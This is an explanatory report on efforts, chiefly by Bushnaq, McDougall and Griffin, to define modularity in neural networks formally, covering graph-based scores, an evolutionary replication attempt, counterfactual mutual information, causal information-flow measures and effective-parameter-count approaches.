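# "What Is The True Name of Modularity?": the search for a formal definition of modules in neural networks

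## Why the authors wanted a definition: the modularity project of early 2022

Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin published "What Is The True Name of Modularity?" in July 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. They wanted a mathematical definition of modules in a neural network, meaning groups of elements that interact more with one another than with the rest of the network. Modularity is the degree to which a network divides into modules. Researchers already had several ways to score it, and the authors were using one they distrusted. As an alternative, they proposed a building block for a definition, which they named counterfactual mutual information. They had tried it only on a thought experiment about coin tosses.

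A neural network is built from units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results to a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its task well, but it doesn't label what each part of the network does. The quantities a network computes internally, such as whether there are whiskers in a picture, are its features. A feature may be represented by one neuron or by a combination of several.

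Modules could make a trained network easier to understand. An analyst could inspect the function of each module and then combine what she has learned into an understanding of the whole, as Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) explain in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. For example, a hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, any of which might interact. If the neurons fall into ten modules of ten, she has 450 pairs of neurons within modules and 45 pairs of modules to consider.

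Bushnaq and his co-authors also hoped that an AI agent's goals might occupy a separate module that researchers could find and modify. They sketched a plan in which researchers would freeze the goal module of a weak, well-behaved AI and train the rest of it to be more capable. They said they highly doubted this would work, and included it to show why anyone would care about foundations.

### From a puzzle in biology to a research project

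The project began with a question that John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised in *Evolution of Modularity* (2019). He asked why biological evolution produces modular designs when genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution on a computer by mutating candidate designs and keeping the best, produce tangled ones. Living things are modular at many scales. For example, organs have distinct jobs, and some pieces of proteins keep working when biologists fuse them to other proteins.

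Wentworth's answer followed the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon's theory of modularly varying goals. An animal that moves to a new environment may face new food while its need for oxygen stays the same. If such requirements change one at a time, a design with a separate part for each has an advantage, because one part can change without the others. Wentworth gave the ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, as a contrasting example. Its job hardly ever changes, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

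Bushnaq, McDougall and Griffin took up the question at the 2022 AI Safety Camp. Callum McDougall's index to the team's posts, *Selection Theorems: Modularity* (2022), names Wentworth as the mentor and records that the work continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The team members, who were new to alignment research, posted their first results in April 2022 after about ten weeks of part-time work.

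They wanted a selection theorem for modularity, which would specify when modules arise in any kind of system. Wentworth had introduced the term "selection theorem" in *Selection Theorems: A Program For Understanding Agents* (2021) for a result about which kinds of internal structure a selection process, such as evolution, machine-learning training or market competition, will tend to produce in some broad class of environments. His standard example is the coherence theorems. They show that any betting strategy that no other strategy beats in every case is equivalent to maximising expected utility, so where selection eliminates the beaten strategies, one can expect to find behaviour of that form.

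Wentworth also saw a practical use for such theorems. Much of what researchers learn by taking one network apart does not carry over to the next architecture. With a theorem, they could trace a structure in the old network to the feature of the environment that selected for it, then use that feature to predict where the same structure should appear in the new one.

Any such theorem requires a definition of a module, and the team ran into this problem early. They wanted to say precisely what makes a change of goal "modular", which the biological papers had left readers to judge for themselves. They called a switch from goal L₁ to goal L₂ modular if some network N₁ that does well on L₁ and some network N₂ that does well on L₂ have identical parameters except within a single module. This definition still depends on a definition of a module. A commenter soon pointed out another problem. If a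 network can do each of two tasks with a tenth of its parameters, one can call that tenth the "module", change all of it, leave the unused nine-tenths alone, and count any switch between the tasks as modular. The commenter suggested discarding irrelevant parameters first. The team preferred this to the other proposed fix, but it requires a definition of "irrelevant".

### True Names

The phrase "True Name" in the post's title is also Wentworth's. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he retells the story of a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made masses of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made lumps of steel. The number of nails was a reasonable proxy for useful output until the factory tried hard to maximise it. This pattern is called Goodhart's law.

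Wentworth claims that some definitions escape the law. In his example, engineers build a secure device and check that its stray radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary recovers the secrets anyway, because correlation picks up only one kind of statistical relationship. For instance, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X squared, their correlation is zero even though X determines Y. Their mutual information, which measures in bits how much you learn about one variable by knowing another, is about 0.92. If the engineers had ensured zero mutual information between the stray signal and the internal ones, the adversary could not have learned the secrets from the stray signal. Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up in this way a True Name. To test a candidate, he wants proofs and experiments showing that systems which satisfy the definition also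 have the other properties one expects of the concept.

One reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample, and that in the physical world it is never exactly zero. Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, then whatever maximises the proxy falls short of the best achievable true value by at most 2ε. Optimising a proxy causes trouble only when the proxy is badly wrong somewhere, typically far from the cases in which people first checked it. This answers the worry about approximation, but leaves open how to establish that a proxy is close everywhere.

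The modularity team wanted one definition that would cover brains, evolved circuits and future network architectures. Most existing scores depended heavily on the type of network, and the team saw no reason to expect a score designed for image-recognition networks to work for transformers, the architecture behind language models.

### Networks as graphs

The score the team used in its own experiments was the Q-score, which comes from the study of graphs, meaning sets of nodes joined by edges. One first chooses a partition, an assignment of every node to one module. For a graph with m edges, the score of that partition is

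Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 if not, and kᵢ is the number of edges at node i. The last factor is 1 when i and j are in the same module and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a module count. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is roughly the number of edges expected between i and j if someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the loose ends at random. Q therefore compares the number of edges inside modules with the number expected by chance.

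Two triangles joined by a single edge form a network with six nodes and seven edges. Each triangle contains 3 of the 7 edges and 7 of the 14 edge-ends, so by chance a fraction ½ × ½ = ¼ of the edges would fall inside it. Treating each triangle as a module therefore gives Q = 2(3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Moving one of the two bridging nodes into the other module lowers Q to about 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one module lowers it to zero.

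The partition with the highest score gives the modules. Even a random graph has some best partition, usually with a score above zero, and so Kashtan and Alon normalised:

Qₘ = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_rand is the average score when the edges are assigned at random, and Q_max is the highest score possible for a graph whose nodes have the same numbers of edges as those in the original graph.

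Q is defined for graphs, so researchers have to turn a neural network into a weighted graph before they can compute it. Some used the sizes of the weights as edge strengths and others used the correlations between neurons' activations, but the team found no choice uniquely justified. A large weight between two modules also doesn't guarantee that they communicate. For example, a neuron in one module might send its activation to two ReLU neurons in another, each with weight 1 and no other input, while everything downstream uses only the difference between their outputs. The two outputs always cancel, but Q still includes both connections at full strength.

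Filan and colleagues worked with a different graph measure, the normalised cut, which had already appeared in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). For each module, divide the total weight of the edges that leave it by the total of its nodes' edge weights, then add up the results:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Low values mean well-separated modules. The two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29, and the worse split with the moved node scores 0.7. Finding the best partition exactly takes too much computation for large networks, so the researchers used an approximate method, spectral clustering, set to find twelve clusters.

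Because any uneven spread of weights produces some clustering, they compared each trained network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Six well-known image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks were more mixed. Most of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies unless training had included both dropout (switching off random neurons) and pruning (deleting weights).

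One of their experiments touched on what modules are for. The researchers put two handwritten digits side by side and trained networks to output the last digit of their sum, a task suited to processing each half separately. For comparison, they trained other networks on pairs of digits of the same class, with that class as the label. The summing networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, as predicted, but their raw n-cut was no better.

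Bushnaq and his co-authors had the same complaint about the n-cut as about Q. Filan and colleagues built their graph from the absolute values of the weights and left out the biases. A ReLU neuron with one input between 0 and 1, a weight of 5 and a bias of −10 never fires. If the bias is 0 instead, the neuron outputs five times its input, but the graph still has the same edge of weight 5. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) partly addressed this by also using correlations between neurons, so that two neurons could count as related without a direct connection. Bushnaq's team called that a step in the right direction, since correlations depend on what the network does when it runs, but the method still relied on the n-cut.

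More worryingly, the team reported in June 2022 a remark by Filan that when his group reran their experiments with a different measure of modularity, they found no more of it than chance would produce. In the team's own comparisons, a measure based on weights and another based on derivatives also gave very different results, and the same network could show statistically significant modularity on one and none on the other. Whether the networks of the time were modular at all seemed to depend on the measure used.

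### The retina experiment

The team had meanwhile tried to reproduce the central experimental evidence for modularly varying goals, from Kashtan and Alon's 2005 paper. The task uses an artificial retina 4 pixels wide and 2 high. Certain patterns on its left half count as "left" objects (L), and certain patterns on its right half count as "right" objects (R). A genetic algorithm evolves tiny neural networks to report whether the retina shows L and R. When Kashtan and Alon kept that goal fixed, they got tangled networks. When they alternated between "L and R" and "L or R" every few training cycles, they reported networks with one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only this final part had to change when the goal switched. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later gave the theory some mathematical support in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution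 of Modular Structure*, where they solved a simplified model exactly. Their solution suggested why modular structure emerges quickly under modularly varying goals and why such goals speed up evolution.

The team's networks were not modular under either the fixed goal or the alternating ones. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and the rule for choosing parents made no difference. The replication was not exact, because the team used a simpler rule for choosing parents than the original paper did, although they tried several, and skipped the paper's other experiment, on logic circuits. They argued, reasonably, that an effect general enough to explain animals' organs should persist despite small changes in the setup.

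They had two explanations. The first was that repeatedly alternating between the same two goals rewards networks fine-tuned to that particular switch. A non-modular network may happen to need even less rewiring than the modular design to get from "and" to "or", and a long run of identical switches is a good way to find it. The second was that their algorithm might simply be unable to find the modular solutions.

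A 2013 paper by Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson made the fine-tuning story more plausible. On nearly the same retina task, with a fixed goal and a penalty on the number of connections, modular networks did evolve. They then adapted faster than non-modular ones to a single switch to an unfamiliar goal. So modular solutions to the task exist and help with a new change, but this doesn't show that they do better when the same change has been repeated hundreds of times during evolution. The mundane explanation also remains possible, because an algorithm without the penalty may never find the modular solutions. To test between the two explanations, the team proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with shared subtasks and never showing a network the same goal twice. They also planned to replicate the 2005 experiment more closely, and to recheck all their results if they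 managed to design a measure based on the information that parts of a network exchange.

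## The 2022 proposal: measuring the information that parts exchange

Bushnaq and his co-authors began by treating interactions within and between modules as communication. Before making this idea precise, they listed properties that a good measure should have, hoping that enough constraints would narrow down the candidates.

"What Is The True Name of Modularity?" argues that a score has to belong to a network together with a partition, and that the most natural partition is the one with the highest score, as with Q. The score should also behave sensibly at the extremes. Two subnetworks that never communicate are perfectly modular. In a perfectly non-modular network, every pair of modules shares the same amount of information, so no partition is better than the rest. A single module containing the whole network also has no communication between modules, so the measure has to handle that trivial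 case carefully. It should also allow modules within modules, as organs contain cells and cells contain proteins.

Their last requirement was that the score should depend on the flow of information, not on the wiring. For example, the connections of a neuron that stays silent on every input shouldn't affect the score. One objection is that evolution and training act most directly on the wiring, so a theorem about what gets selected for should be about wiring as well. Their answer, which they called a naive guess, was that selection may favour modular information flow, with modular wiring as a frequent by-product. They suspected that modules correspond to the abstractions that brains and networks use, and abstraction is a matter of information.

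### Shared information and exchanged information

Counting the numbers that pass between neurons is a crude way to measure communication, because it ignores how the receiving neuron uses them. By this count, all neurons with the same number of incoming connections receive the same amount of information. But a neuron might respond only to whether its incoming signal is above zero. If the signal is above zero for half of the network's inputs, the neuron receives 1 bit. If it is above zero for 90% of them, the neuron receives only 0.469 bits, because the outcome is easier to guess.

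Mutual information takes such differences into account. One runs the network on its training data, records how often each activation b of neuron B occurs together with each activation c of neuron C, and computes

I(B:C) = Σ P(b) P(c|b) log₂[P(c|b) / P(c)]

Here P(c|b) is the probability that C has activation c when B has activation b. If knowing b makes no difference to the probabilities for C, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0. Activations vary continuously, so they were sorted into about ten buckets, and each bucket was treated as a single value.

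However, B and C can share information without exchanging any. "What Is The True Name of Modularity?" gives the example of a network that reports the number of ducks and the number of shadows in a picture. If the network computed the two counts on completely separate tracks, it would be perfectly modular. But if ducks cast many of the shadows in the training pictures, the two counts rise and fall together, and the tracks have high mutual information.

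An obvious remedy is to subtract whatever B and C both share with the input, A. The three-way mutual information is

I(A:B:C) = I(B:C) − I(B:C|A)

where the last term is the information that B and C still share once one knows A. In an ordinary network A determines both activations, so nothing about them remains uncertain and this term is zero. The three-way information then equals I(B:C), and subtracting it leaves zero for every pair of neurons in every such network.

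This can't be right either, because C can use what B sends even when one could work out B's output from A. Suppose A is the number 345,789, B divides it by three, and C adds the result to the original number. "What Is The True Name of Modularity?" also gives an example in which Christine factorises 659,011,734,457 and gives Bob the answer. Bob clearly learns something from her unless he does the factorisation himself, but by the subtraction rule he learns nothing, because the number already determines its factors.

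To capture this, the authors wanted to treat B's signal as uncertain even though the input determines it. They proposed running the network on the training data a second time while forcing B to take values it would not normally take for those inputs, and recording how C responds. In the notation of causal inference, do(B=b) means setting B to b from outside. Their measure, counterfactual mutual information, is

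I(B:C) = Σ P(b) P(c|do(b)) log₂[P(c|do(b)) / P(c)]

This formula differs from the ordinary one only in the "do". The authors were least certain about which values to force on B, and how often. As a starting point, they suggested drawing b from B's usual distribution, independently of the input. C then gets the usual mix of signals from B, but they no longer match the input. Bob is in a similar position if he knows what sort of answers Christine gives but not which answer belongs to which number.

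### Three coin tosses

"What Is The True Name of Modularity?" gives no proof that this is the right formula. It mentions a coin-toss thought experiment in which the formula seemed to work, but does not spell it out. The three cases below were calculated for this report. In each, the input A is a fair coin showing 0 or 1, and neuron B copies it.

In the first case, C copies A and has no connection to B. The ordinary mutual information between B and C is 1 bit because they always agree. When someone sets B to a random value, C still follows the coin, so P(c|do(b)) is ½ whatever b is. This equals P(c), so the new measure gives 0, as it should.

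In the second case, C copies B. B and C share 1 bit, but they share that same bit with A, so subtraction wrongly gives 0. When an intervention sets B, C takes the same value. P(c|do(b)) is therefore 1 for the matching value, while P(c) is ½, so the new measure again gives the correct answer, log₂(1/½) = 1 bit.

In the third case, C computes A XOR B, which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree. In normal operation B always equals A, so C is always 0 and P(C=1) is 0. Under intervention B often differs from the coin, and C is 1 half the time. The formula then divides ½ by 0, and the result is infinite.

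The division by zero comes from using C's ordinary distribution for P(c), as the proposal's notation does. Even without a zero, the result can be too large. If some other part of the input made B differ from A one time in a hundred, P(C=1) would be 0.01 and the formula would give about 2.3 bits, although B has only two values and can't carry more than 1 bit. In a real network, any activation of C that appears only under intervention would make the result infinite.

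One can fix this by using C's distribution under intervention in the denominator as well. In the XOR case, however, that distribution is ½ and ½, the same as for each separate value of b, so the measure is 0 even though flipping B flips C whichever way the coin has landed. The effect disappears only when one averages over the two sides of the coin. If one keeps B random but calculates the measure separately for heads and for tails, b determines C, and the measure is 1 bit in both cases.

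### An older version of the measure

In *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006), Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani had already devised nearly the same measure as the post's. They compared measuring information flow to tracing a river by adding dye. Any dye found downstream must have come from where it was added. Likewise, if an experimenter sets part of a system to random values, any trace of those values elsewhere must have come from that part. They warned that the analogy is imperfect, because flows of information, unlike flows of water, can't simply be added together.

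One of their examples shows why observation alone can't measure the information that parts exchange. Two cells hold a 0 and a 1. In one system the cells swap values at every step, and in the other each cell flips its own value. An observer sees the same alternating sequence in both systems. If an experimenter changes one cell, the change reaches the other cell only in the system that swaps. Their measure gives 1 bit of flow for that system and 0 for the other.

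Ay and Polani's formula for the flow from B to C is the same as the one in the 2022 post, except that its denominator is C's distribution under intervention. The formula therefore never diverges. It gives 0 for the first coin case, 1 for the second, and 0 for the XOR case.

They also defined a version in which the experimenter holds other nodes at chosen values. This can separate direct from indirect effects, which matters once a network has more than two modules. For example, a node might hold the results of two independent fair coin flips and send one directly to the output and the other through an intermediate node. The total flow is 2 bits, of which 1 remains when the experimenter holds the intermediate node fixed.

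Holding A fixed still gives zero in the XOR case, because B copies A and so has only one possible value once the experimenter sets A. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) made this objection with the same XOR example in *Quantifying causal influences*. They pointed out that the connection matters, since without it C would not be 0 for both sides of the coin. In a neural network, the input determines every activation, so a measure that holds the whole input fixed and lets B follow from it gives zero everywhere, just as subtraction does.

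The result can also change with the wiring. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, two nodes copy a coin and a third computes the XOR of the copies. Holding one copy fixed leaves the other free to vary, and they found 1 bit of flow from the coin to the output. So if A reached C through a relay neuron instead of directly, holding the relay fixed could recover the missing bit, even though C would compute the same thing. Janzing and colleagues argued that the strength of a connection into C should depend only on how C responds to its inputs and how often each combination of inputs occurs.

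Their own solution was to intervene on the connection and leave the neuron alone. Imagine cutting the wire from B to C and feeding the loose end with random values drawn from B's usual distribution. The strength of the connection is the difference that this makes to the behaviour of the whole system:

strength = Σ P(a,b,c) log₂[P(c|a,b) / Σ_b′ P(c|a,b′) P(b′)]

In the XOR case, C is normally certain to be 0. With the wire cut, C is 0 only half the time, so the strength is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. The table gives the number of bits from B to C in each case.

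| | C copies A | C copies B | C = A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutual information | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtracting the three-way term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 2022 formula as printed | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Ay and Polani, nothing held fixed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Janzing and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ay later revised his approach in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2021), proposing to ignore differences between inputs that do not affect the receiving node. This version correctly credits B when C copies B. But he designed the contributions of A and B to add up to the mutual information between C and the two together. In the XOR case C never varies, so the total is zero and B gets no credit. This answer is defensible, because a constant signal carries no information in normal operation. For finding modules, though, 1 bit seems better, since removing B would change what C does.

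Interventions also test behaviour that the network may never show in practice. In another pair of examples from Ay and Polani, a node Z receives two copies of the same coin flip. In the first system, Z always copies the first one. In the second, Z copies it only when the two agree, and otherwise picks at random. The copies always agree, so the two systems behave identically. But the flow from the first copy to Z, with the second copy held fixed, is 1 bit in the first system and about 0.31 bits in the second. A modularity score built on interventions would also be sensitive to behaviour that never occurs. Drawing b from B's usual distribution keeps each value realistic, but can still pair it with an input it would never occur with.

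### From pairs of parts to a whole network

"What Is The True Name of Modularity?" suggests a simple procedure for turning the measure of exchange into a measure of modularity, comparable to the Q-score for graphs, in the case of two modules. For every possible way of splitting the network in two, the procedure measures how much information the halves exchange under intervention. The split with the least exchange gives the modules. The modularity score is the average exchange over all splits divided by this minimum.

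Suppose four neurons form a chain, and assume for simplicity that exchanges between pairs add up. The first two neurons exchange 1 bit, the middle two 0.1, and the last two 1. Of the seven ways to split the chain in two, cutting it in the middle gives the lowest exchange between the parts, 0.1 bits. The average is 1.2, so the score, which is the average divided by the minimum, is 12. If the middle pair also exchanged 1 bit, the average would be about 1.7 and the minimum 1, so the score would be about 1.7. In that second chain, splitting off a single neuron at either end gives the same minimum as cutting in the middle. Small modules naturally send little information, and the proposal calls for a weighting to correct for this but leaves open which one to use.

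When two modules exchange no information, the minimum is zero and the score is infinite. That may be acceptable for a perfectly modular network, but the silent neuron from the list of requirements causes the same result. If a split puts this neuron on one side and everything else on the other, the two sides exchange nothing, so a single silent neuron would make any network look perfectly modular. Multiplying the exchange by a weight wouldn't help, because the product would still be zero.

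The number of splits is also a problem. Twenty neurons have 524,287 two-way splits, and each extra neuron roughly doubles the number. "What Is The True Name of Modularity?" acknowledges that the full procedure would take too much computation for a real network, but the aim was to find the right definition first and a faster way to compute it later. The paper suggests estimating the average from a random sample of splits and using a genetic algorithm to search for the minimum. Most of the search could use a substitute that takes less computation, with the full measure as an occasional check. One candidate is the old graph measure based on weights. Another is the number of independent dimensions in the interface between two modules, which the paper suggests could be found from the second derivatives of the network's output.

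A related idea did badly in a language model. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a September 2022 post from another project under Wentworth, looked for bottlenecks in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, where modules might pass on condensed results. It found clear narrowing in some layers but none in the attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text. Transformers also add each block's input to its output, so information can bypass any bottleneck. The post examined whole layers rather than the boundary between two proposed modules, so it tested the shortcut only indirectly.

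The proposal also left the number of modules open. Stephen Fowler had just tackled that question for graphs in another project that Wentworth mentored. *Identification of Natural Modularity* (Fowler, 2022) uses the example of a deck of cards in which an edge joins any two cards of the same suit or value. The n-cut alone can't determine how many groups the deck has, because it tends to rise with the number of groups and is zero when there is only one. Fowler proposed calling a number of groups natural if exactly one partition into that many groups has the lowest n-cut. Four is natural because only the division into suits achieves the minimum, but two is not, because there are three equally good ways to pair up the suits. He also counted thirteen as natural, with the cards grouped by value, but this seems to be a mistake. Splitting three suits into three groups each and the fourth into four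 also makes thirteen groups, with the same n-cut of 10.4. A member of the modularity team replied that many other rules would also single out partitions that are easy to specify, and that nothing yet showed this one to be correct.

The formula covers only one direction, but if B and C each extend over several layers, information can pass from B to C and back. The authors said they had some ideas about this. They had also begun to doubt that individual neurons were the right units for defining modules, after a suggestion from another researcher, Quintin Pope.

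A commenter asked how to estimate the probabilities, which is difficult for many activations at once because the number of possible combinations is enormous. Bushnaq replied that there was no underlying distribution to estimate, because the probabilities depend on which inputs the network is given. Bushnaq thought the sensible choice was the training data, for which one could count how often each activation occurred. Someone else suggested checking whether random noise as input gave similar results.

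Counting works for single neurons sorted into ten buckets, but a module of ten such neurons has ten billion possible states, so most of the states that occur might occur only once. If the experimenter tries each state of B on only one input, she records one response from C for each state, and the formula gives the same result as if B completely determined C, even if they have no connection. To avoid this, she would have to try each state of B on many inputs, which multiplies the computation needed. Bushnaq's reply explains which distribution to aim for, but doesn't solve this problem.

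### Experiment nine

In June 2022, two weeks before the post, the team published a list of ten experiments on modularity that they hoped other people would help to run. The ninth was to train a very simple network, for instance on the retina task, and apply all the available measures of modularity to it. These included the Q-score and measures based on weights, derivatives, neurons that activate together, and mutual information. The team was also working on counterfactual mutual information as a candidate measure.

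They wanted to know which measures picked out similar modules, and whether some partitions looked obviously better in a drawing of the network. They also suggested trying to construct networks that score well on a measure without being modular, and asking whether ordinary training might produce such networks. This would have directly tested whether a measure deserved to be called a True Name.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording made a similar comparison at about the same time in *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022). They trained many feedforward networks on classification tasks and grouped the neurons within each layer. Some of their measures compared how neurons respond to changes in the input, and others compared how changes in neurons affect the output. Dropout greatly increased modularity, while other forms of weight regularization had smaller effects. However, they did not measure how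 much information modules exchange, and neurons in the same layer of a feedforward network don't send each other signals.

The day after the post appeared, a member of the modularity team wrote that the team had not started testing its measure. Callum McDougall's index lists only one later post in the series, on a different question. The team does not appear to have published any results from experiment nine.

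## From neurons to features: the authors' second definition, 2022 to 2024

By the end of the 2022 post, Bushnaq and his co-authors doubted that modules should be groups of neurons, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Dividing the neurons into groups would then split features between modules. They considered building modules from directions in activation space instead, where a direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. But every layer has infinitely many directions, so they needed a rule for choosing among them.

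### Features in the curvature of the loss

In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) looked for such a rule in the loss, the measure of a network's errors that training tries to reduce. They considered a network trained to perfect loss. Small changes to its parameters may raise the loss steeply, gently or not at all, depending on the direction of the change. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. If the loss is flat in many directions, the solution lies in a broad basin, which training should be more likely to find. Some researchers also suspected that networks in broad basins do better on new data.

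Their example is a network that computes

f(x) = Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos(x)

Its features are a constant 1, x and cos(x), which are also the derivatives of f with respect to the three parameters. If the parameters change by a, b and c, the output for input x changes by a + bx + c cos(x). With squared error as the loss, the loss rises from zero to

Σₓ (a + bx + c cos(x))²

Multiplying out the square gives terms such as 2bc Σₓ x cos(x). The sum in this term is the inner product of the features x and cos(x): their product on each training input, added up over all the inputs. Up to a constant factor, these inner products are the entries of the Hessian. If the inner product of two features is zero, they are orthogonal, and changing the parameter of one doesn't affect how much the loss rises when the parameter of the other changes.

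Suppose the training data contain only x = 0 and x = π/2. On these inputs cos(x) equals 1 − 2x/π, so it is a linear combination of the other two features. Raising Θ₀ by 1, lowering Θ₁ by 2/π and lowering Θ₂ by 1 therefore leaves both outputs unchanged. The network has three parameters but only two independent features, so the loss is flat along one direction in parameter space.

McDougall and his co-authors proposed applying this idea one layer at a time. They would calculate the inner products of a layer's activations, find orthogonal combinations of neurons, and rewrite the weights in terms of these combinations. This would solve the problem of the pair of ReLU neurons that distort the Q-score because their outputs always cancel. In the new description, one feature is the sum of the two outputs and the other is the difference. The difference is always zero and nothing uses the sum, so neither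 feature connects the pair to the rest of the network.

A commenter, carboniferous_umbraculum, objected that the calculation treats the network's output as a single number, although most networks have many outputs. The loss's second derivatives can then mix the outputs, and the plain inner products appear only for losses such as squared error. Bushnaq replied that the single output was just an example and the mathematics should carry over. He also asked whether any loss in practical use mixes outputs, and the commenter conceded that the point mattered less than it first seemed. But cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, does mix them, because raising the probability of one answer lowers the others. The authors' later work avoided the problem by using squared error to compare networks' behaviour.

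The commenter also questioned the word "feature". In the example, f is a weighted sum, so its derivatives are exactly what one would call features. In a deep network, the derivatives also depend on the current parameter values, and it is less clear what they represent. Bushnaq answered that the calculation was only a "suggestive hint". He said the team had been looking for a definition of independent features because it wanted an elementary unit on which to build a definition of modularity.

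### Counting the parameters that matter

Second derivatives do not fully describe a basin. A commenter on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a later post by a former enthusiast, illustrated this with losses that depend on a single parameter w. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0, but their basins differ in width. The loss stays below one millionth when w is within 0.001 of zero for w², about 0.03 for w⁴, and 0.1 for w⁶.

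Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning due to Sumio Watanabe, measures how the volume of the basin changes with the permitted loss. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted this to the study of trained networks at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They replaced the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of an altered network and those of the original. V(ε) is the volume of parameter settings whose behavioural loss is below a tolerance ε. The effective parameter count is

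N_eff(ε) = 2 × d log V(ε) / d log ε

If n parameters each add their own squared term to the loss, V is proportional to ε^(n/2) and the count is n. A parameter with no effect on behaviour counts as zero, and one that adds a w⁴ term to the loss counts as half a parameter.

The count can depend on the tolerance ε. For a loss of 0.01w² + w⁴, the parameter counts as about a half when ε is far above 10⁻⁴, where the fourth power dominates, and as one when ε is far below it. Bushnaq and his co-authors wanted this flexibility because a trained network contains noise that nobody needs to interpret. They left the choice of ε as an open problem, but suggested that researchers might base it on how much networks vary when trained on the same task from different random starting points.

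The local learning coefficient is half the effective parameter count in the limit of small ε. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a small coefficient means more of the nearby parameter settings reach a similarly low loss. Singular learning theory predicts that learning favours such solutions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) quantifies this preference for an idealised learner that follows Bayes' rule. If two solutions have similar training loss, having two fewer effective parameters multiplies a solution's odds by roughly the number of training examples. Real networks learn by gradient descent, so it is an additional assumption that they have the same preference.

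### Why separate modules should need fewer parameters

A free direction is a way of changing the parameters that doesn't change the network's behaviour. If the loss is w₁² in a network with three parameters, w₂ and w₃ are both free, and changing them together by any amount leaves the loss unchanged. But free directions can't always be combined. With a loss of w₁²w₂², starting with both parameters at zero, changing either one alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both to 0.1 raises it to 0.0001. The settings with zero loss form a cross instead of a whole plane, and the effective parameter count is 1, not 0.

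Bushnaq and colleagues argued that this blocking can't happen across modules that are completely separate. Suppose two modules read different parts of the input, produce different parts of the output and have no connections between them. The behavioural loss is then the sum of two terms, one depending only on the first module's parameters and the other only on the second's. A free change in one module stays free whatever happens in the other, so their degrees of freedom add up. In connected modules, free changes can interfere as w₁ and w₂ do. All else equal, a network with separate modules therefore has fewer effective parameters, and learning should favour it. The authors were now deriving a definition from an argument about what gets selected, whereas in 2022 they had wanted a definition first and a selection theorem afterwards.

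Real modules pass variables to each other. If module M₁ passes a variable v to module M₂, a change inside M₁ that alters v may block a free change in M₂. Only free changes in M₁ that leave v unchanged are certain to avoid this. Each variable passed between the modules is therefore a constraint that reduces the set of free changes guaranteed not to interfere.

Weak connections should remove less. If v reaches M₂ through a weight w, altering v by an amount Δ raises the loss by roughly w²Δ². To keep the loss below ε, Δ² has to stay below ε/w². A small weight thus has the same effect as a looser tolerance. Suppose that a connection of strength 1 would cost γ effective parameters, and so shrink the volume of acceptable settings by a factor of ε^(γ/2). A connection of strength w shrinks it by (ε/w²)^(γ/2). Comparing the logarithms of the two factors gives

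cost = γ × log(w/√ε) / log(1/√ε)

The penalty is γ when w is 1 and falls to zero when w is √ε. Any smaller w is undetectable at that tolerance. The shrinkage factors from independent constraints multiply, so their logarithms add.

This rule doesn't fully match the effective parameter count, which is the rate at which volume changes with ε. For a fixed weight w well above √ε, that rate doesn't depend on w. Bushnaq and his co-authors got their formula by writing w as a power of ε and holding the power fixed, so the weight shrinks along with the tolerance. The logarithms are easier to justify as a measure of lost volume, which is still relevant to how easily training finds a solution.

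The result was a new way to identify modules. One draws an interaction graph, whose nodes are features and whose edges show how strongly one feature affects another. One then chooses the partition that minimises

Σ log(w/√ε)

over all the edges between modules that are stronger than √ε. With ε = 10⁻⁴, √ε is 0.01. Using logarithms to base 10, an edge of strength 1 contributes log(100) = 2 and an edge of 0.1 contributes log(10) = 1. Two edges of 0.1 therefore count as much as one edge of 1, although their ordinary sum is only 0.2.

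This balance depends on the tolerance. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the strong edge contributes 3 and the two weak ones 4 together, so cutting the strong edge now gives a lower total than cutting the two weak ones. The choice of ε, which is an open problem, therefore affects which modules one finds. The rule also needs a way to avoid the trivial partition into a single module, which cuts no edges and so has a total of zero.

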